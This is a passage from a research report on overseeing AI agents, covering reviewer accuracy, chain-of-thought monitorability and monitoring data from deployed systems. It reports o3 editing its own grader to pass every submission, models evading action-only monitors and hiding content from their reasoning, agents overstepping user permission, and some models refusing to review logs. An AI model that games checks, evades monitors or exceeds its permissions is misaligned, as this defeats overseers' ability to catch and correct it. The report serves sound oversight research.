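These experiments cover only approvals and final checks. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that the developers also set limits before the agent starts and plan the work with it. This preparation may prevent mistakes that the developers would miss afterwards.

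### AI models reading long transcripts

Boredom doesn't affect AI reviewers, but they can lose track of where they are in a transcript. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can find the faulty steps in an agent's transcript. Four people with software experience marked 841 errors in 148 transcripts, spending 30 to 40 minutes on each transcript. Some transcripts came from agents that answered research questions on the web, others from an agent that repaired software. The reviewing model had to identify each faulty step and the kind of error.

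The best model of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both right for 18% of errors in the web transcripts and 5% in the software transcripts. The software transcripts averaged about 617,000 tokens, roughly twice as many as the web transcripts, and three of the eight models couldn't process them. Accuracy fell on every measure as transcripts got longer. More reasoning helped a little, with o3 scoring 0.26 out of 1 for naming the kinds of error at low effort and 0.30 at high effort.

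In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), the reviewer had to pick the one decisive mistake in the log of a team of agents that had failed its task. GPT-4o, reading the whole log at once, correctly named the responsible agent in about 54% of the logs from a hand-built team, compared with 12% for random guessing. It did much worse at finding the step where the mistake occurred, and even the best method, which went through the log step by step, succeeded in only 7% to 9% of these logs, compared with 4% for guessing. In the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, every method's success rate was close to zero.

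A reviewer that narrows the search would still save an investigator time. GPT-4o came within five steps of the decisive mistake in 43% of the logs, but a random guess is often that close in a short log. People also find the task hard. Three experts spent 84 hours on 184 failures and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first judgments.

In May 2026, Madvil, Dym and colleagues at the AI evaluation company Deepchecks tested three models newer than GPT-4o on the TRAIL transcripts (*Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, 2026). They also had GPT-5.4 judge each step separately, and added checks on the run as a whole. The table gives the share of flagged steps that the human annotators had marked as faulty.

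| Reviewer | What it read at once | Web research | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Whole transcript | 55% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Whole transcript | 34% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Whole transcript | 26% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 | Whole transcript | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 | One step at a time | 82% | 86% |

About 29% of the steps in TRAIL contain a marked error, so a reviewer that flagged steps at random would score about 29% overall. When the newer models read a whole transcript at once, they did hardly better than chance on the web transcripts and far worse than chance on the software ones. They were much better at naming the kinds of error, so they seem to notice that something is wrong but attribute it to the wrong step. GPT-5.4 did far better when it had less to read at a time, and it then did no worse on longer transcripts than on shorter ones.

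The measure ignores errors that the reviewer never flagged, so the 82% and 86% don't show what share of all errors the reviewer caught. The human labels are also inconsistent. For the same malformed command, annotators sometimes blamed the model's step and sometimes the tool's, so a reviewer can lose points for a correct answer.

Reading step by step also has a weakness, because some mistakes span several steps. Madvil and colleagues describe an agent that failed to find a figure in a video, kept repeating a malformed command and then made up an answer. Judging single steps caught the malformed command but missed the repetition, while judging the whole run did the reverse.

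### Finding cheating is easier than finding errors

Reviewers score much better when they only have to decide whether a run contains misconduct. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) repeated an earlier METR test with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At a 5% false alarm rate, the best reviewers caught nearly all reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on the scoring of its task.

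Cheating often leaves plain evidence. In one log, OpenAI's o3 edited the function that graded its work and wrote in its chain of thought that the official scorer would now treat every submission as correct. Every AI reviewer flagged it. An agent that forgets about refunds writes no such sentence, because it hasn't detected its mistake. So the high catch rates for reward hacking are a poor guide to how many honest errors the same reviewers would find.

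Hall and Thompson found that the harder they tried to catch every case, the more false alarms they got. They conclude that the models they tested are not a feasible way to catch nearly every case but are extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is. An estimate is easier because known errors can be subtracted. If a reviewer flags a share f of all runs, catches a share c of the bad ones and wrongly flags a share a of the good ones, the true share of bad runs is

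(f − a) / (c − a)

Suppose a reviewer flags 9% of runs, catches 80% of bad ones and has a false alarm rate of 5%. The true share of bad runs is then (0.09 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), or about 5%, even though more than half of the flagged runs are harmless. This method fails for rare problems because nobody knows the false alarm rate precisely enough. If one run in a thousand is bad, the reviewer flags 5.08% of runs, compared with 5% if none are bad.

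### What help does for a weaker reviewer

AI can also help a person review by pointing out problems or organising the evidence. In the coding experiment, people who missed most silent defects readily found the blatant ones, where a comment beside the failed check worked like an accurate critique. The comment was always right, so this result shows what perfect help could do. An AI critic will sometimes raise false objections, and a reviewer much weaker than the critic may be unable to tell which ones to ignore.

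In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested less perfect help in three studies, each with twelve people who checked the work of a web-browsing agent. One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a child's price that it couldn't find. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

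The researchers then compared ways to summarise a finished run. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is only rough because the tasks differed between the designs, but participants' explanations support it. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

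In the final study, twelve new participants used both the ordinary display and an improved one with a checklist of requirements. Their accuracy was 73% with the ordinary display and 77% with the improved one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When they correctly spotted an error, they took 230 seconds with the improved display and 271 with the ordinary one. But when they wrongly accepted an answer, they were more confident with the improved display, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6.

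The checklist's source may explain the extra confidence. The researchers wrote it by hand from the agent's account, so if the agent mistakenly reported meeting a requirement, the participant saw a green tick. Hossain and colleagues built their summaries from an independent record of the agent's actions. People who read these summaries decided a few seconds faster than people who read the same facts in time order, and approved 24% of unsafe requests rather than 33%. That improvement could also be chance, but a summary that doesn't depend on the agent's account can at least contradict it.

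Debate between two AI systems is meant for cases where the judge can't check the work directly, but in Engels and colleagues' model it was hardly better than guessing when the judge was much weaker. People in the coding experiment also sometimes misread evidence of a defect. Better arguments from an assistant don't fully make up for a judge who can't interpret them.

### Agents that check less in a team

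A company with hundreds of agents might let them review one another. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of the same model, each made up of a project manager and eight coders. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were asked to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to meet both targets. The safety score was the share of sepsis patients that the program caught.

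With Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model tested, the teams' programs scored 59 percentage points lower than single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models and 5 or less for the remaining two. In another task, involving a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. So neither a model's general ability nor how it behaves alone predicts how a team of its copies will behave.

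The coders tended to keep to their own part of the program. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program on real data, to discover that it harmed patients, and to try to fix the harm once they had discovered it. Staying within an assigned task is usually good behaviour in an agent, but here it meant that no agent took responsibility for the overall result.

Averaged over the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. The difference shrank to 4 points once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and attempted a fix. Another Claude model labelled these behaviours from the transcripts and had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels. In the recommender task, the same behaviours clearly explained the gap for only one model.

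Peer review didn't reliably help. The researchers tried having a separate reviewer for each coder, having coders review one another, and having the manager review the work. They also told reviewers to judge the safety of the whole system, but this worked no better. A group chat helped somewhat with the two strongest models on the sepsis task.

In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification before dividing up the work, and one coder was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any file. This brought teams back to the level of single agents on the sepsis task, and within a few points of it on the recommender task for every model but one. All the models were Anthropic's, so the remedy still needs testing on others.

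If several of the software company's coding agents share a project, they resemble these teams. For the payment migration, the company would do better to put one agent in charge of the whole result than to have each agent approve another agent's files.

### Whether reviewers improve with the systems they review

Oversight could keep pace if each new model is also a better reviewer, and some results support this. GPT-5.4 judged single steps well, and the reviewers in Hall and Thompson's test caught nearly all the reward hacking. But the TRAIL transcripts came from o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are much older and weaker than GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4's result doesn't establish how well a model can review the work of agents as capable as itself.

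An agent and a reviewer built on the same model may also share blind spots. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes and fixes 90 itself. A reviewer with unrelated weaknesses that catches 90% of the remaining ten would miss one, while a copy of the agent might miss seven. There are signs of a related problem in practice. Hall and Thompson quote METR's observation, from an incident investigation, that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing.

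Srinivasan and colleagues' experiment provides some contrary evidence. The coder in charge of safety usually got the problem fixed, even though it ran on the same model as the coders who had overlooked the harm. The model was already able to find the fault but needed to be given responsibility for safety. Some apparent blind spots may therefore result from badly assigned jobs, which are much easier to correct.

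Stronger models don't always make more useful reviewers. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to review the logs in Hall and Thompson's test, although they might have complied with a different prompt. Human reviewers don't improve with each model release, and some of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed thought their own skills were getting worse because AI did the work, as one would expect from Bainbridge's argument.

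The amount a reviewer has to read depends on whether it rereads earlier steps. A transcript of 1,000 steps with 600 tokens each is about as long as the average software transcript in TRAIL. A reviewer that judges each step separately reads 600,000 tokens. A reviewer that rereads everything so far before judging each step reads 600 × (1 + 2 + … + 1,000), or about 300 million tokens, which is 500 times as much. Doubling the number of steps doubles the reading for separate judgments and roughly quadruples it for rereading. Looking for errors within one step therefore takes fairly little reading, but looking for errors that only show across many steps takes far more as agents work for longer. The billing assistant's transcripts are so short that the difference hardly matters.

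People still have to review whatever the AI reviewer can't settle, and the amount depends on more than the agent's accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 29.6% of one system's work and 39.2% of the other's.

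## Whether models' written reasoning still shows what they are doing

A reviewer can judge only what the record contains. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor and colleagues call the chain of thought the most informative part of that record at present. It can reveal a wrong plan before the agent acts on it, and it can explain why the agent made an edit that looks routine. But models don't write it to inform reviewers, and the newest models can do much more without it than earlier ones could.

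### Why hard tasks needed written steps

A language model computes each token by passing numbers through a fixed stack of layers. When each step of a calculation depends on the one before, the number of layers limits how many steps the model can do in one pass. If the model writes down an intermediate result, it can read the result back and continue the calculation in another pass, starting from the first layer. On a long enough problem, the model needs to use its text as a scratchpad in this way.

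Suppose a coding agent has to find the tax rate for an old payment by tracing the payment to a customer, the customer to a contract, the contract to a country, and the country to a rate. If the model can follow only two of these links without writing, it has to note the contract on the way, so a reviewer can see if it picked the wrong one. A model that can follow all four may write only the final rate, and the reviewer then can't see which contract it picked, even though the model wasn't hiding anything.

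In July 2025, researchers from several rival companies and UK AISI published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which described readable reasoning as an opportunity that might not last. They asked developers to consider how design decisions would affect it.

In *Monitoring Monitorability*, OpenAI's researchers then measured how much the reasoning helps monitors. They multiplied the share of bad runs that a monitor catches by the share of good runs that it passes, so a monitor that catches 90% of bad runs and passes 95% of good ones scores 0.855, while one that flags everything scores zero. Monitors that read the chain of thought did better than those that saw only actions, and longer chains of thought were usually easier to monitor. A company might therefore be better off with a smaller model that writes more than with a larger one that writes less, though it would pay for the extra computing.

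### What the reasoning can add

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, make the idea exact. Let X be the request, Z the chain of thought, O the output and Y the property that a monitor looks for, such as whether the code rounds sums wrongly. One ideal monitor predicts Y from the request alone, and another reads the chain of thought as well. The difference in their accuracy is the uplift, δ, and it obeys

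0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X))

The mutual information I(Y; Z | X) measures how much, on average, the chain of thought reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows the request. If it is zero, nobody can learn more about Y by reading the chain of thought.

Suppose coding agents round sums down in half of their runs, although the accounts require rounding to the nearest penny. A monitor that reads only the request is right half the time. The agent writes that it will round down in 80% of the bad runs and none of the good ones. An ideal monitor flags only the runs with that sentence, so it is right 90% of the time, an uplift of 40 percentage points. The formula's limit here is 92 points, which is loose, and the limit matters mainly when the information is close to zero. If the agent mentioned rounding down in only 2% of the bad runs, the uplift would be one point.

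What an agent leaves out of its written reasoning can also reveal a fault. If agents mention refunds in every run that handles them correctly, a run that never mentions refunds is probably faulty, even if the agent didn't notice the omission. A monitor can catch this only if it can compare the run with what good runs normally contain.

One might expect that reasoning the model needs for its task must also help the monitor. Anwar and colleagues show that this doesn't follow, because the information in the reasoning about the output splits into two parts:

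I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

The last term covers everything about the output that has no bearing on Y. For example, an agent could plan every table name in the new database without writing anything about rounding. Its reasoning would then contain a lot of information about the output but be useless for finding the error.

In this model, Y depends only on the request and the output, so someone who understood the finished code perfectly would learn nothing more about Y from the reasoning. The reasoning is useful because nobody understands all the code from a four-day migration perfectly, and because a monitor can read a plan before the code is written.

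Real monitors also fall short of the ideal one. Anwar and colleagues show that the resulting loss of accuracy is at most √(2ε), where ε is at most the sum of two errors. The information gap is the monitor's failure to infer from the reasoning what the agent will do. The elicitation error is its failure to identify the problem even with correct information about what the agent will do. A monitor might not interpret "floor the totals" as rounding down, or it might do so but fail to flag that rounding down is not allowed in the accounts. If it misses half of the telltale sentences for either reason, its accuracy in the example falls from 90% to 70%.

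Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem with current models. A model that monitors its own runs predicts its own behaviour exactly, so it has no information gap, but it may still fail to recognise rounding down as a problem. Elicitation error formally describes the blind spots that an agent and a reviewer built on the same model may share.

### How much models now do without writing

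UK AISI measures unwritten reasoning by giving models mathematics problems to answer without written working. It measures a problem's difficulty by how long a student who is good at mathematics competitions would need to solve it. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's December results, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that take such a student about 40 minutes. The best of the models tested earlier solved problems that take the student about 6 minutes.

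The jump may be somewhat exaggerated. An earlier estimate from the institute, given in OpenAI's system card for Astra, was 30 minutes. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that the institute, which had limited time for that test, warned that the model might have seen some of the problems in training.

But a separate estimate using different tasks was similar. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's 50% horizon without written reasoning at probably 15 to 40 minutes, within a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly every task in the suite, the same problem METR had with its own time horizons. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

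A forty-hour migration is far too long for any current model to do without writing down its reasoning. If a model could do 6 minutes of the work at a time without writing, the migration would divide into 400 pieces. If it could do 40 minutes at a time, there would be only 60, and an agent that wrote only what it had to could leave 85% fewer notes. This calculation is crude, because database work differs from competition mathematics and agents write more than the bare minimum, but it suggests that the chain of thought will shrink long before it disappears.

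A clerk at a telephone company answers most billing questions in a few minutes, so a strong model may already be able to answer them without writing out its reasoning. The company loses little if the model does so, because its accounts department can check the answers directly.

Developers report the same trend. OpenAI states in its system card that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is partly because Astra writes less. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) records that Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. Google DeepMind says Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its past models, although it still finds the reasoning legible and informative.

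UK AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. They still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words, and 凤凰网科技 notes that the institute has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use. In tests of deliberate evasion where the monitor saw only the models' actions, recent models got past it more often than earlier ones did. The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially for conduct that takes long reasoning or is hard to disguise, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself. Taylor and colleagues reported in December that some of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening faster than they had expected.

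### What makes unwritten reasoning grow

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines four factors that might affect monitorability: pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and data that other models generated. It uses two proxies rather than measuring monitorability directly. The first is what a model can do without a chain of thought. The second is controllability, meaning how well a model can follow instructions about what to write in its chain of thought.

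Lower perplexity in the pretrained model improved its ability to reason without text, as did some changes of architecture. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase controllability. OpenAI calls both proxies imperfect but expects models' reasoning to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. The proxies' main weakness is that they measure only what a model could leave unwritten. A model that can solve a problem without writing out the steps may still write them, in which case a reviewer loses nothing.

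The link with perplexity matters because Pachocki proposed perplexity as the measure for pacing AI development. On OpenAI's own figures, pretraining loss has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as before. If lower loss brings more unwritten reasoning, forecasts based on data up to April should have fallen short, as they did. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence that perplexity and unwritten reasoning are strongly correlated and asks every leading developer to publish the relationship for its own models.

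Equally capable models can therefore be very different to oversee. OpenAI's o3 had about the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o and owed its much higher scores to post-training, which taught it to reason at length in text that a monitor could read. A model that reached the same scores through better pretraining might need much less written reasoning. As Kaplan objected, a limit on pretraining loss would miss progress from post-training, but it might slow progress from pretraining, which is harder to monitor.

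The evidence on reinforcement learning is less consistent. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models had surprisingly little control over their chains of thought. Control rose somewhat with model size but fell quickly with more post-training and longer reasoning, which was reassuring because developers were adding both. By September, some models showed much more control. For chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed instructions about its reasoning in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%, according to the system card figures in *Astra is hard to monitor*. The March result came partly from open models, and different training recipes may have different effects. Developers can't assume that with more post-training, models' written reasoning will still accurately show what they are doing.

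A model's written reasoning can become less useful even if no one trains the model to obscure it. In Anwar and colleagues' experiments, the chain of thought sometimes became uninformative even when training put no pressure on its content.

### Looped models

A looped model runs the same layers several times before it writes each token. Looping a 48-layer model four times gives it an effective depth of 192 layers, and looping it eight times gives 384, without making the model larger. In principle, this lets the model do more steps that depend on one another between one written token and the next, so it could follow all four links from the payment to the tax rate without writing down an intermediate step.

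*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) tested whether this makes the reasoning less informative. In most of the tasks, the request included the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. A monitor then judged whether the model's reasoning acknowledged relying on the guess.

The score corrects for questions a model would have answered correctly without the hint. Suppose a model gets 40% of questions right without the hint and 80% with it. At least half of its correct answers with the hint are then due to the hint. If its reasoning acknowledges the hint in 30% of all the correct answers it gives with the hint, the score is 30% divided by 50%, or 60%.

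The researchers used two small models from one family, Ouro, because users can change the number of loops without retraining them. In stress tests, going from four loops to eight lowered the score on three of the eight tasks. In logic, the smaller model's score fell from 78% to 42%. Scores on the other five stayed fairly stable. Harder questions, poorer answers or shorter reasoning did not fully explain the declines.

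Wang and colleagues compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth and found no sign that the looped models were systematically harder to monitor. This comparison is noisier than the controlled test because the models also differed in their training data and style. However, the controlled test used models that are probably hundreds of times smaller than the leading ones.

These results bear on a dispute about why Astra is harder to monitor. Press reports said that Astra uses a looped design, though Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. Tomek Korbak, then a researcher at OpenAI, attributed the drop in monitorability to a jump in intelligence, not to the architecture or training pressure against the chain of thought. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that this can't be the whole explanation, because its author would have expected 5 to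 9 minutes of unwritten mathematics from a model of Astra's general ability, not 30.

The gap is suspicious, but it is weak evidence for any particular cause. The expectation came from a trend among older models, which could easily be too low because it predates the faster fall in pretraining loss. The Ouro results don't settle the cause either, since they show that extra loops can reduce monitorability but don't necessarily do so. To identify the cause, outsiders would need to know how Astra works and compare the same model with and without the extra depth.

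### What the experts expected in May

Before most of these results came out, UK AISI interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profits and universities for *Loss of Oversight*. It concluded that existing methods largely work well for today's systems and that developers could benefit from applying them more widely. It also found more than twenty ways these methods could stop working.

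Oversight could become harder even if models conceal nothing. A model may reason in its internal state instead of in writing because that is more efficient. It may store its memories as strings of numbers instead of notes, so people can't read what it has carried over from earlier work. It may keep learning between sessions, so the model in use is no longer the one evaluators tested. Its work may also become harder for people to understand. UK AISI warned that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely track many of these properties.

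In a personal note, Taylor adds that faults a model is unaware of are usually much harder to catch. His examples are faults that researchers deliberately trained into models, but the point applies at least as much to an honest agent that has overlooked something.

The experts disagreed about whether models that reason internally will replace those that reason in text. They also disagreed about whether developers can train models to support oversight, for example by reasoning more openly, and trust them to keep doing so outside training. Finally, they disputed how much staged tests for misconduct prove.

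For systems that aren't hiding anything, the most practical disagreement is over whether it's enough to watch what they do. Some experts think it may be, provided that software can block a suspicious action, undo it, or ask the model to try again. Others think developers also need strong evidence about the model itself before release. The argument for watching actions is that an agent can't damage a database without doing something to it, but an overseer can't block a bad edit, such as the rounding error, if it can't tell the edit from a good one.

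### Watching actions and activations

Recent evidence on monitoring actions alone is mixed. *Astra is hard to monitor* notes that OpenAI's action-only monitor worked better on Astra than on earlier models, while UK AISI found the opposite in its tests of evasion. Honest agents are closer to OpenAI's case, but a monitor may still miss their mistakes.

The software company could check the results of the payment migration instead of judging the edits. It could run the old and new systems side by side for a week and compare every balance. The rounding error would appear on the first day, even if the agent had written nothing about it. This works because the old system supplies the right answers, but when an agent writes a new product, there is no old system to compare it with.

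The other fallback is to monitor a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it runs. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations recorded in runs with and without some problem. It computes a weighted sum of the activations, fitted so that the sum tends to be high when the problem is present. The model computes the activations anyway, so a probe adds little computation, and it still works when the model writes nothing.

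In September, OpenAI listed activation monitoring among the alternatives it was investigating. By late October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring. The next layers are an AI reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, and then people respond.

Methods that examine a model's internal representations are less mature. In their May report, Taylor and colleagues found that auditors use these methods experimentally, but that the methods are not yet ready for broad use where safety depends on them.

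If these methods improve, they could recover some of the information reviewers lose as models write less. In the tax example, they might show which contract the model was using. But someone would have to establish that this reading is accurate without the written notes that could once have confirmed it. Probes are also limited to detecting what their makers trained them to detect.

Reading a model's activations doesn't help when the model lacks the relevant information. If an agent's software never passed an error message on to the model, as in Ezell and colleagues' example, the model's activations don't represent the bug either.

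### Keeping the reasoning readable

Developers may be able to train models to write more informative reasoning. Anwar and colleagues propose a reward that needs neither a monitor nor examples of misconduct. The model attempts the same task 16 times. For each attempt, the researchers divide the probability of its output given its own chain of thought by the average probability of that output given each of the 16 chains. The reward rises with the logarithm of this ratio.

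If an output has a 50% probability given its own reasoning and 5% on average, the ratio is 10 and its logarithm is 2.3. If the reasoning is generic enough to fit any of the 16 outputs, the ratio is 1 and the reward is zero. A model could in theory earn the reward by copying its output into its reasoning, but the researchers did not see this happen.

Bakker and Anwar (2026) report in *Monitorability Is Trainable* that the method improved monitorability in three test models whose reasoning had become less informative for different reasons. In one, training had compressed the text. Monitors also became better at predicting unsafe answers from models with undamaged reasoning. The reward favours information about the output in general, so a model could still write more about table names and nothing about rounding. The method also needs testing on much larger models, such as those whose reasoning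 is becoming sparser.

Outsiders can't tell whether any of this works unless developers publish measurements. Davies and Bearman describe monitoring as a chain of five conditions, each with an indicator that developers could report. The last column applies their conditions to the payment migration.

| Condition | What developers would report | How it could fail in the migration |
|---|---|---|
| The model needs written reasoning for complex work | Access for qualified outsiders to the raw reasoning and details of the architecture | The agent finds the tax rate without noting the contract |
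| People can read the reasoning | A legibility score | The notes shrink to abbreviations that only the model can follow |
| The reasoning matches the computation | Scores on tests of faithfulness | The notes give one reason for an edit, but another one drove it |
| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | The share that it misses | The monitor reads "round down" and sees nothing wrong |
| The reasoning adds something to the actions | The difference in a monitor's performance with and without it | The notes only repeat the commands |

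The order helps with diagnosis because the earliest broken condition shows where monitoring first failed. Davies and Bearman chose the five indicators from 21 candidates and compared them with what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published. None of the three had reported all five, but each indicator had been reported by at least one developer, so reporting the full set looks feasible.

The figures are hard to compare because each developer mostly uses its own private tests. In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the datasets in OpenAI's test suite and the code for its score in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. Other developers can now use the same method, but outsiders still can't apply it to a model whose raw reasoning they can't see. Developers have a commercial reason to withhold that reasoning, since rivals could use it to train their own models.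 Davies and Bearman would therefore give access only to qualified third parties, and would have their audit repeated by evaluators who work inside the companies or by an independent verification body.

They also hope that if developers published the figures, a decline would damage their reputations. Astra's case is discouraging. OpenAI disclosed the drop and warned that similar drops in future models would probably soon leave it much less confident in its ability to detect many forms of misaligned behaviour. It drew heavy criticism but still released the model.

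## What records from deployed systems show

AI companies hold logs of millions of agent runs, and in 2026 some began to publish figures from them. The logs record real work, which tests only simulate. But each set of figures covers only certain users and a limited period, and in most cases the company that sells the model compiled it.

### How long agents run and who stops them

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses data from late 2025 and early 2026 on Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and on its API, through which other firms build products on its models. In Claude Code, the researchers timed each turn from when the agent started work until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over the period. The length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes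 in late September to over 45 minutes in early January, then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled.

The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic thinks it came partly from users trusting the agent more and giving it harder tasks. The figures cover only interactive sessions, so they leave out agents that run with no user present, and many of the software company's two hundred agents would run that way.

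People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, compared with more than 40% for people with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that new users rarely need to interrupt because they approve each action in advance, while experienced users watch and step in when something goes wrong.

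That is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't measure how many errors users catch. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% they stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The logs don't show how many errors users should have interrupted but didn't.

The agent also stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but these stops help only when an agent detects its own uncertainty.

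Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million tool calls (single actions such as a command or a search) made through its API. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for highly complex ones, where approving every step is least practical. Only 0.8% of the actions seemed irreversible. At that rate, a company whose agents took 5 million actions a day would have 40,000 irreversible ones to review. Spending ten minutes on each would require about 830 reviewers, so even requiring human approval only for irreversible actions may be impractical.

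These API figures are rough. Anthropic could examine only individual tool calls, without seeing the rest of the run. It couldn't tell whether a financial trade was real or simulated, or whether a person later checked the result in the customer's own system.

### More output than anyone can read

Anthropic's staff are a more extreme case. *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026) summarises a study of the company's workforce that it published in October. By August, the agents that employees started and steered were working six hours for every hour those employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed more than half their working week to read everything the agents wrote.

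Fortin also reports that interactive sessions were idle about 80% of the time, waiting for a person to answer. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, instead describes the figure as the share of delays that came from waiting for people. On either reading, faster models would save little time in these sessions, and the easiest way to speed them up is to ask people fewer questions.

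*When agents scale, human-sized systems break first* (Neely, Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May and more than 30,000 a day in September. Anthropic's *Agentic coding is straining CI* reports that the number of automated test jobs rose 25-fold in six months. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review was already the constraint in June. Unless the time people spent on review also grew twelvefold between May and September, each change got less review time on average.

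### Full coverage and fifty reviews a week

In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a set of figures that it hopes other leading developers will adopt. The figures cover how much AI research AI performs, how well people and monitors oversee agents, and how the company divides its computing power. They appeared days after Anthropic's chief executive had called for a coordinated slowdown. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic's aim of narrowing the gap between what developers know and what the public knows.

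Three measures of oversight are coverage, the share of agents' actions that pass through a monitor; review latency, how long review takes; and the escalation rate, how often the system intervenes. A Korean summary, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), reports that in August coverage was 100%, the system blocked 0.002% of actions, and people reviewed about 50 cases a week. About 30,000 agents were active at once on the busiest internal platform alone.

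If each of those 30,000 agents acted only once a minute, day and night, they would take 43 million actions a day, and the system would block about 860 of them, or 6,000 a week. Fifty human reviews would cover fewer than 1% of the blocks and none of the actions the monitor let through. Oversight therefore depends almost entirely on the monitor's accuracy, which coverage doesn't measure. A monitor that approved every action would also have 100% coverage. The low block rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses a lot.

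Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports error rates for a related monitor, a classifier that approves or blocks a coding agent's riskier actions in place of the user. The company built it because users accept 93% of permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove users are careless, but it is consistent with the experiments in which people approved many actions they should have refused.

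The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter flags suspicious actions, then a slower check reasons about them and allows the harmless ones. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 real tool calls from its employees and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

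The second stage removed most of the false alarms but more than doubled the misses. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For instance, a user who asks an agent to clean up a code change has not given it permission to overwrite the project's history. These agents were trying to help, so the test largely concerns honest mistakes.

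With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes overreach that nobody noticed. That overreach is probably harder for a classifier to detect, so the 17% estimate may be too low. The software developer Simon Willison points out that even after an update in August, auto mode would have failed to prevent 11% of cases.

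The classifier's false alarm rate is 200 times the block rate in Anthropic's August figures, so the two numbers must come from different monitors, different thresholds or different ways of counting. Readers therefore can't simply use the 17% to work out how many unwanted actions get past the company's internal monitoring.

### OpenAI's alerts and the 35-second halt

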